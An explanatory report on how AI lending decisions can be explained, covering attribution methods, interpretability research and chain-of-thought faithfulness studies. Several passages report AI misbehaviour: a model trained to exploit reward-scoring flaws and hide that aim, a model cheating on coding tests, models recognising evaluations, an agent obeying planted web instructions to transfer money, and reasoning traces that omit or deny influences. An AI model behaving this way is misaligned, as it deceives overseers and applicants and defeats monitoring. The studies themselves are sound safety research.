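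If a model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.40 when the average is 0.60, completeness requires income's share to be −0.20. That share depends only on the applicant's score and the average, so it doesn't show whether another £1,000 of income would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The general proof extends this idea. It assumes that the input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the comparison group includes values outside that range. It also assumes a rich family of possible models, in which a model can do one thing near the applicant and something quite different further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but purely linear models don't. Within such a family, one can fix any behaviour near the applicant and adjust the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value.

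A test that uses the shares to decide between "more income helps" and "more income hurts" therefore has no guarantee of beating a coin toss. In statistical terms,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two kinds of model. A perfect test would score 1 on both, whereas a coin toss scores 0.5 on both and already reaches the limit.

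The theorem rules out some common readings of SHAP. A negative share for income doesn't imply that raising income would help, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores income. The shares still correctly divide the prediction's difference from the average, and the theorem doesn't apply to someone who has other information about the model.

A worst case may also be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and checked the attributions for 20 examples against what happened when they changed the inputs. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at showing which way to change an input, or whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but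 every method was close to chance on images.

They propose testing the model directly by running it many times. They calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. That is easy for a credit model that takes a fraction of a second to run. Such testing is also a post-hoc method, closely related to searching for a counterfactual, so the theorem favors one kind of post-hoc explanation over another.

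*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple models if some inputs are correlated, and recommends assigning shares of the output to groups of inputs instead. For example, a bank could report one share for income, rent and savings together rather than a separate share for each.

### Extending the methods to language models

In a credit model, the inputs are columns in a table and the output is one number. Both are less clear for a language model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists the choices analysts have to make. The output might be the next word, the whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The inputs might be words, sentences, retrieved documents or the developer's standing instructions. Analysts may also need to attribute part of the output to examples in the prompt. The calculations take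 a lot of computing power.

A model's own output also complicates attribution, because the model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece becomes an input to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" that covers all the preceding text points mainly to "Le chien est", which helps to predict what comes next, while one limited to the English sentence points to "black".

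Nguyen measured this with 120 factual questions on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Without that restriction, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Those earlier words depended on the question, so its 25% share doesn't show that the question hardly mattered. Similarly, if the lending agent writes "income appears unstable" and then "refuse", an attribution for "refuse" may point to that remark and largely miss the bank statement behind it.

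To prevent this, Nguyen wants every attribution to specify five things: the quantity it explains, what it holds fixed, which part of the output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which inputs can receive a share. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which built the more readable model Steerling-8B, and so has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of rival methods. But the translation example is easy to check, and the proposal would improve post-hoc methods rather than replace them.

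Access is another obstacle, because many companies sell the use of their language models without revealing the internals, so customers cannot compute gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) offers a method that works without internal access and assigns shares of credit to whole sentences. It criticises some earlier methods for needing too much computation to be practical on generated text. The old doubts about quality also remain. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that attribution methods have hidden biases towards certain words and positions in a text.

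A language model can write an explanation without doing the calculation, but the explanation may be wrong. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that language models have great potential for explaining other systems, but warns that they invent things and that a different prompt can produce a very different explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records described the same thing and then explain their decisions. ChatGPT-5 gave a formal explanation in the style of LIME. The study judged this to be a rationalisation rather than the computation that had taken place, so a bank that wants a LIME explanation has to run LIME.

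Madsen and colleagues, also at Guide Labs, argue more broadly that ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so nothing guarantees that its workings will match the concepts or inputs in a later explanation. Their other objection, that an equally accurate model might have had different reasons, applies just as much to a scorecard.

### Fixing the question in advance

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of these findings and still keep using the methods. They mainly reply that an attribution needs a precise question, which the organisation should write down before it sees any results. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that the user should define the task first.

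For a lender, this would mean deciding in advance who belongs to the comparison group, how to fill in unknown inputs, and which changes an applicant could realistically make. A bank that had committed to comparing people with all applicants would have to tell the invented applicant that a short credit history was the main reason. It could not switch the comparison to approved applicants so that it could cite "low income", which was easier to defend. A regulator could go further and set the comparison group for every lender, which would also make refusals from different banks comparable.

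The second reply is to report how stable each explanation is. The bank can test this by repeating the calculation with a different random sample, tiny changes to the application, or a model retrained on the same data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* raises the possibility of giving each share as a range instead of a single number, but describes the right way to do this as unsolved. If the invented applicant's shares were −0.25 for history and −0.15 for income, each give or take 0.02, the bank could name history first. If the margin were 0.15, the bank would have no basis for ranking them and should give both.

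The bank also needs to check its reasons against the model, by changing the input it has named and running the model again, because an explanation can be stable without reflecting what the model has learned. An edge detector, for example, draws the same outlines whatever the network has learned. SHAP or LIME can narrow down the candidate reasons, and the direct test can then confirm or reject them. All of this is practical for a credit model with a few dozen inputs.

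An agent is much harder to test in this way. If the bank removes a gap in employment from the application, the agent may request different documents, and its recommendation may change because of what they contain. The bank can hold the original documents fixed, which shows how the gap affected the agent's reading of that file, or let the agent start again, which shows how the gap affected the whole investigation. The two tests can give different results. An applicant who wants to know whether they were refused the loan because of the gap probably needs the second test, which the bank would have to repeat many times.

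## The case that research on network internals will supply real explanations

A bank can show that a gap in employment changed a model's decision by running the model again on an altered application, but this test doesn't show how the network used the gap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by studying the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. If they succeed, a bank could explain a refusal by describing the calculation behind it, even for a model with billions of parameters.

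### The optimists' forecast

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out the optimists' case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that developers would run on a model before releasing it, to check for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to deceive. He would "bet strongly" on such a scan becoming reliable within five to ten years. Anthropic's own target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

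Finding faults is a smaller task than explaining every output, but Amodei expects interpretability to help with explanation too. His example is mortgage lending, where the law requires decisions to be explainable and so keeps opaque models out. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, as Amodei writes that the company will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that place a high value on explanations.

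### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in a network's layer that computes one number. In image networks, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could trace how the car neurons used the wheel neurons. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found a few neurons like these, but the vast majority each responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

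The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and must represent three concepts. It could use these pairs of values:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 |
| Employment | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Religion | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. The two neurons' values together still identify the concept if only one is present. If employment and religion occur together, their values add up to −1 and 0, the exact opposite of the values for debt. A network can tolerate such collisions if most concepts are absent from most texts.

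### Sparse autoencoders

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the internal states of the first. It approximates each state *x*, a long list of numbers, as a sum of features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of values, like a row in the table above, and *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Most strengths should be zero. One common version of the training procedure minimises

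‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features

The first term measures how much of the original state the sum does not reproduce. The second adds a penalty λ for every feature in use, much as RiskSLIM does for every line of a scorecard. A larger λ gives a shorter description that leaves out more of what the network computed.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, they or another AI system read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and write a label for it. One label in a language model was "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains a billion, the researchers found about 3% of them.

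### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which they first used on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. The method has four steps:

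1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons, using 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. They run the replacement on one prompt. For the attention layers, which move information between words, they copy the pattern the original model used. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the next word.
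4. They remove whatever had little effect and group features with related meanings by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

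### Changing a mechanism to test it

A graph like this is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

They also ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a convincing diagram, because the answer could have stayed "Austin".

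Some successful tests are more informative than others. The technique holds the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Even then, a changed answer does not identify the main cause. In another of the researchers' experiments, a model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup because earlier training had made it favor chocolate in recipes. Suppressing one group of features changed the answer to "vegetables", although the graph showed that most of the support for chocolate came through other routes. In a lending model, a test like this could show that a feature affected a refusal without showing that it was a principal reason.

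### What the graphs showed about arithmetic and poetry

The clearest case of a model misdescribing its own workings is how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used two routes at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

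That is how schools teach addition, so the explanation was plausible, but it did not describe how the model reached its answer. The researchers also traced the model's calculation in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that nobody designed.

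The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text where a reader would have no reason to suspect that the model was adding. In an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

In rhyming couplets, the model often activated features for the last word of a line before writing the line's first word. The team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, and the model ended the new line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems, either because the model did not always plan or because their tools missed the plan.

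### Whether the features beat simpler tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted evidence that sparse autoencoders could be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The task was to recognise prompts with a harmful purpose, including ones designed to get past the model's safeguards.

The simpler alternative was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, with weights fitted to examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the probe scored over 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

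The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original state. Its score was almost as high on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded some information relevant to the task.

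In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found, over many datasets, that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. The team wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results had repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to explain models. A linear probe can detect that a prompt is harmful without showing how the model computed this or whether the model uses that information. A bank could use a probe to flag problems, but it could not give the probe's output as its reason for refusing a loan.

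The autoencoder's labels helped the DeepMind team find a fault in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also made the comparison fairer to the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose such faults too.

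Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did badly. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. They also doubt that a fixed set of "true concepts" exists. Without one, researchers have no reference for checking whether the features they find are correct.

The team made research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to narrower questions, such as what changes inside a model between two versions and how deliberately deceptive models work. It argues that a partial account can be enough for a particular purpose, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

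Researchers still disagree about how to judge success. Smith and colleagues want methods to compete on tasks that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, which is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible. Competitive tasks protect better against wishful thinking, but the winning method may explain nothing, as the linear probe shows. The more relevant test for an explanation of a loan decision is whether it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the part of the network it describes.

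### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a different way of reading internal states. Their Jacobian lens turns a state into a list of words that it disposes the model to write, now or later. For a state *h* at a given layer, and leaving out a rescaling step,

word scores = W × J × h, where J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h

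*J* measures how a small change in *h* would change the model's final internal state, averaged over 1,000 texts. *W* is the model's table for converting that state into scores for each possible word. Averaging isolates what a state would lead the model to write in general, not just in one text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

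They call the states that the lens can describe the J-space. It holds at most about 25 concepts at a time and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states, but it affects the model's answers far more than its size suggests. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Replacing the J-space part with another item's put that new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%.

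The paper borrows the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, but takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

Other tasks hardly used the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, although the swap affected only the first.

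This limits what the lens could prove about a loan refusal. If "religion" appeared while a model assessed an application, the word might have played no part in the refusal. If it did not appear, religion could still have affected the decision through processing outside the J-space. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, which excludes phrases such as "debt-to-income ratio", though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

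The article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat those tests without access to the models' internals.

### Finding faults before release

Anthropic's target for 2027 concerns detection, so the most relevant evidence comes from models with known faults. Researchers had trained one such model to do what the automated scoring programs used in AI training would rate highly, including by exploiting the programs' supposed flaws, and to conceal this aim. The chocolate soup was one result of this training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. It was active in one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversation format.

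Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same hidden aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even on neutral questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

They had similar success with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent in the comparison model. Later safety training reduced both this signal and the model's misbehaviour but eliminated neither.

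This is real progress, but well short of reliably detecting most problems. The researchers knew what was wrong with both models, so they knew which words to look for. Amodei describes a harder exercise, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some used interpretability tools. One planted flaw is too few to estimate how many flaws the tools would miss, and the 2027 target depends on that number.

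Internal evidence could still change how a developer interprets its safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens sometimes produced "fake" or "fictional" during an evaluation, which suggests that the model internally represented the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not previously appeared. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it has recognised the test, which a developer could not learn from its answers alone.

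Amodei expected internal scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. Outsiders would have little reason to trust a scan that found nothing worrying unless the developer stated in the system card, the report published with a new model, what the scan looked for and how often it had missed known faults.

### What stays unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error terms have no interpretation. The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention layers moved information from one word and not another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model.

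That last gap can hide a crucial step. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in French, the link between the idea of an opposite and the answer "large" ran mainly through attention, which the graph could not capture. In a lending model, the missing step might be the one that links an applicant's neighbourhood to a low reliability score.

A separate problem is that a label may describe a feature's behaviour only roughly. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responded to text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" does no harm when the question is about state capitals, but it could mislead someone who used the same feature to explain a legal answer.

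Researchers often score labels automatically. An AI system writes a description of a feature, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. Smith and colleagues point out that a good average score can be misleading, because most of an autoencoder's features could represent particular pairs of words, which are easy to label, while a few unreadable features that are always active carry most of the important information. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. This corrects the average, but even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. Intervention tests are needed to show how the feature affects the output.

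The researchers mainly reply to these doubts by arguing that partial knowledge can still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist, but say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not help an applicant whose refusal is among the three-quarters of cases the graphs leave unclear.

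### Does this meet NIST's definition?

The graph for the Dallas question is what NIST calls "a representation of the mechanisms", though it is partial and covers only one prompt. It is better supported than most post-hoc explanations because the researchers tested it by changing the mechanism itself. NIST doesn't specify how complete a representation must be, so a developer could argue that even a partial graph satisfies the definition.

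However, the definition refers to how whole systems operate, and nobody has anything close to a full account of a large language model. The gaps also matter legally in US lending, because a graph with error terms and missing attention steps cannot show that a refusal notice includes every principal reason. Amodei himself argued in 2025 against requiring companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what a law should require them to do.

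A bank could still use an attribution graph to find reasons that nobody had thought to list, then test each one by changing the application. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces free software that produces these graphs for some openly available models, and describes them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. A bank that rents a closed model would depend on its supplier to produce the graphs.

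These graphs are also harder to use on agents, because each one explains the choice of only one word, or part of a word, in one context. A lending agent may produce thousands of words before it reaches "refuse", and the reason for the refusal could be in any of them.

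## The case for models that state their own reasoning

An AI lending agent may write thousands of words in ordinary language before it recommends refusing a loan, and the bank can read them without special tools. If the applicant asks for the reason, the bank can ask the model and get a fluent answer within seconds. Supporters of this approach accept that the answer may be wrong, but they hope that training and checks can make it faithful. They also point out that on hard tasks, the text a model writes is part of the computation.

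### Traces, justifications and reports

A language model can write about its own decisions in three ways, and a test of one is only weak evidence about the others.

- A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can therefore shape it.
- A justification comes afterwards, when someone asks the model for its reasons. It cannot have shaped an answer that already existed.
- A report on an internal state concerns what is happening inside the network, such as which concept is active or how much weight income carries.

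*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) separates justifications from raw traces because justifications are meant for users, and warns that they tend to favour plausibility over strict faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a justification when it claimed to have carried the 1 in adding 36 and 59, while the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion came with traces. A refusal letter drafted by a model is also a justification, even if the bank keeps the trace on file.

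### Why hard tasks need a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, makes the case for traces. The argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each piece of text, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in order. A later layer can send its results back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes, which enters at the first layer in the next step.

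A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, much as someone doing long division needs paper for the intermediate results. The design alone doesn't guarantee that people can understand that text, but models first learn from human writing, and Korbak and colleagues observe that models mostly keep using words in their usual sense.

On easier tasks, a model may still think out loud even though it doesn't need to. Its trace can be informative, but the reasoning that produced its answer may have happened inside the network instead. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so on harder tasks. Only necessity gives much assurance that the trace contains reasoning the model used.

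A lending agent may need many steps to work out which documents to request and what to do when two of them conflict. But it may need hardly any to turn ten facts about an applicant into "refuse", so a bank has the least reason to trust the sentences the agent writes just before its recommendation.

Traces have already helped catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite a model that followed instructions planted in a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank that read this line in its agent's trace would see the agent's stated reason for the transfer, which the transfer record alone could not show.

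### Experiments with hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit a decisive influence on its answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added a bias to the prompt, for example by attributing one of the answers to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The trace referred to the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its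 answer. When further training led models to exploit the hints for reward, their traces referred to this less than 2% of the time.

These figures are low, but they may be an improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do.

Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and the hint always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked the trace for it:

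faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The models switched in 10,276 cases and, according to an AI judge, mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as a mention, and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

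The choice of judge matters just as much. Young's second check accepted any trace that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three AI judges. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace depended on the hint.

| Hint in the prompt | Main judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
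| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor appears in nearly every trace but is given as a reason for the answer in only about half. The same gap can arise in lending. In their experiment on religion and loans, Arcuschin and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and then dismissed it as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A keyword search would count that as disclosure, although the dismissal would be false if the background had affected the decision.

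Applicants usually see only the final answer, where omissions are much more common. By a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a bank that bases its letters on the final answer may omit the reason it needs to state.

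Models can also deny an influence outright. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used hints in the question but wrote that they saw none.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a reasoning trace can omit the hint and still be faithful in what it includes. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any account in words has to be selective.

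They took traces that had failed the hint test, mostly from small models, and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had affected it. In many settings the answer changed for more than a fifth of the traces, and in one for 60%. They also showed that a trace can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments then lead it to that answer.

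Next they had the models answer each question 128 times to see whether the hint would eventually be mentioned in a reasoning trace. The chance that the professor hint was mentioned in at least one of 16 traces was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in data or formatting, more attempts barely raised the chance.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks. If only one trace in ten mentioned the hint, the chance of finding a mention among 16 would already be

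1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

Repeated runs could still help a bank discover an influence nobody had thought of, but they don't make the single trace behind its refusal of one applicant any more complete.

The distinction between an incomplete trace and a false one matters to a developer because the remedies differ. It does little to help a US lender, because a refusal notice that leaves out a principal reason breaks the rules either way.

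### Ordinary questions

A planted hint is an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the right answer is always yes to one question and no to the other. Fifteen leading models, and one that had been through only the first stage of training, each answered every question ten times.

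One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the river was south of the salt flat, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model usually answered no again, writing that places on different continents could not be compared in this way. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and produced arguments to justify it.

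The team counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to favour yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 was unfaithful on 0.37% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short limit on its reasoning trace, on only two pairs.

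Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues have not proved that the models settled on an answer before writing out their reasoning. Reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then change the answer. However, the team also found that the lean toward one answer was already partly present in the model's internal state before the reasoning trace began.

The test behind the very low rates for reasoning models can detect only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, and better models contradict themselves less. The test could easily miss a bias like the one in the religion experiment, which showed up only across thousands of paired applications.

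The same loan study casts doubt on whether training a model to reason makes it more open about its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer. The test excluded almost the same share of candidate factors because the models cited them (97.0% and 97.2%), and the same number of hidden biases remained in each model. Another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often if they suggested good English and 4.4 points more often if their tone was formal, mostly without giving either as a reason.

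### Whether self-explanations predict behaviour

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and others, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. A second model then had to guess how the first would decide a related case that differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

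gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. An explanation from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

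Some explanations misled the observers. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observer models guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would keep going again.

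The models seemed to have the most trouble describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task. When they predicted someone's income, changing the person's education made a badly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing the person's sex or race made no difference. Social bias did not account for most of the misleading cases.

These results are encouraging, but a model's stated reasons could predict its behaviour without causing it, just as the formula that journalists fitted to COMPAS scores could predict the scores without being how COMPAS produced them. The prediction test is the closest to what an applicant needs to decide what to change before applying again.

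### Scoring a trace for legibility and coverage

Nobody can yet compare a reasoning trace with everything the network computed. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed scoring two properties that are easier to measure, each from 0 to 4. Legibility means that a person can read and follow the trace, and coverage means that it contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer.

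| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others do not | Some steps, but several important ones are missing |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout, in the language of the question | Every step needed to reach the answer |

Legibility and coverage scores can differ. A complete proof in a language the user doesn't read would score badly for legibility and perfectly for coverage. Wrong turns don't lower the coverage score, provided the necessary steps are there.

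An AI model scores the traces. To check its scores, the team damaged good traces. Turning passages into nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting an important step lowered the coverage score but often left legibility unchanged.

The scoring covered only hard tasks that the model had solved correctly. On an easy task, the trace may be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. On a task the model failed, a muddled trace might only show that the task was too hard for it. Five leading models of 2025 averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. The scorer was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five. A second scorer gave similar results, though it was also a Gemini model.

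Emmons and colleagues say explicitly that this does not measure faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added numbers by the schoolbook method would score well on both counts, though it was false. High coverage is evidence about the model's reasoning only when the model needed the steps it wrote to complete the task.

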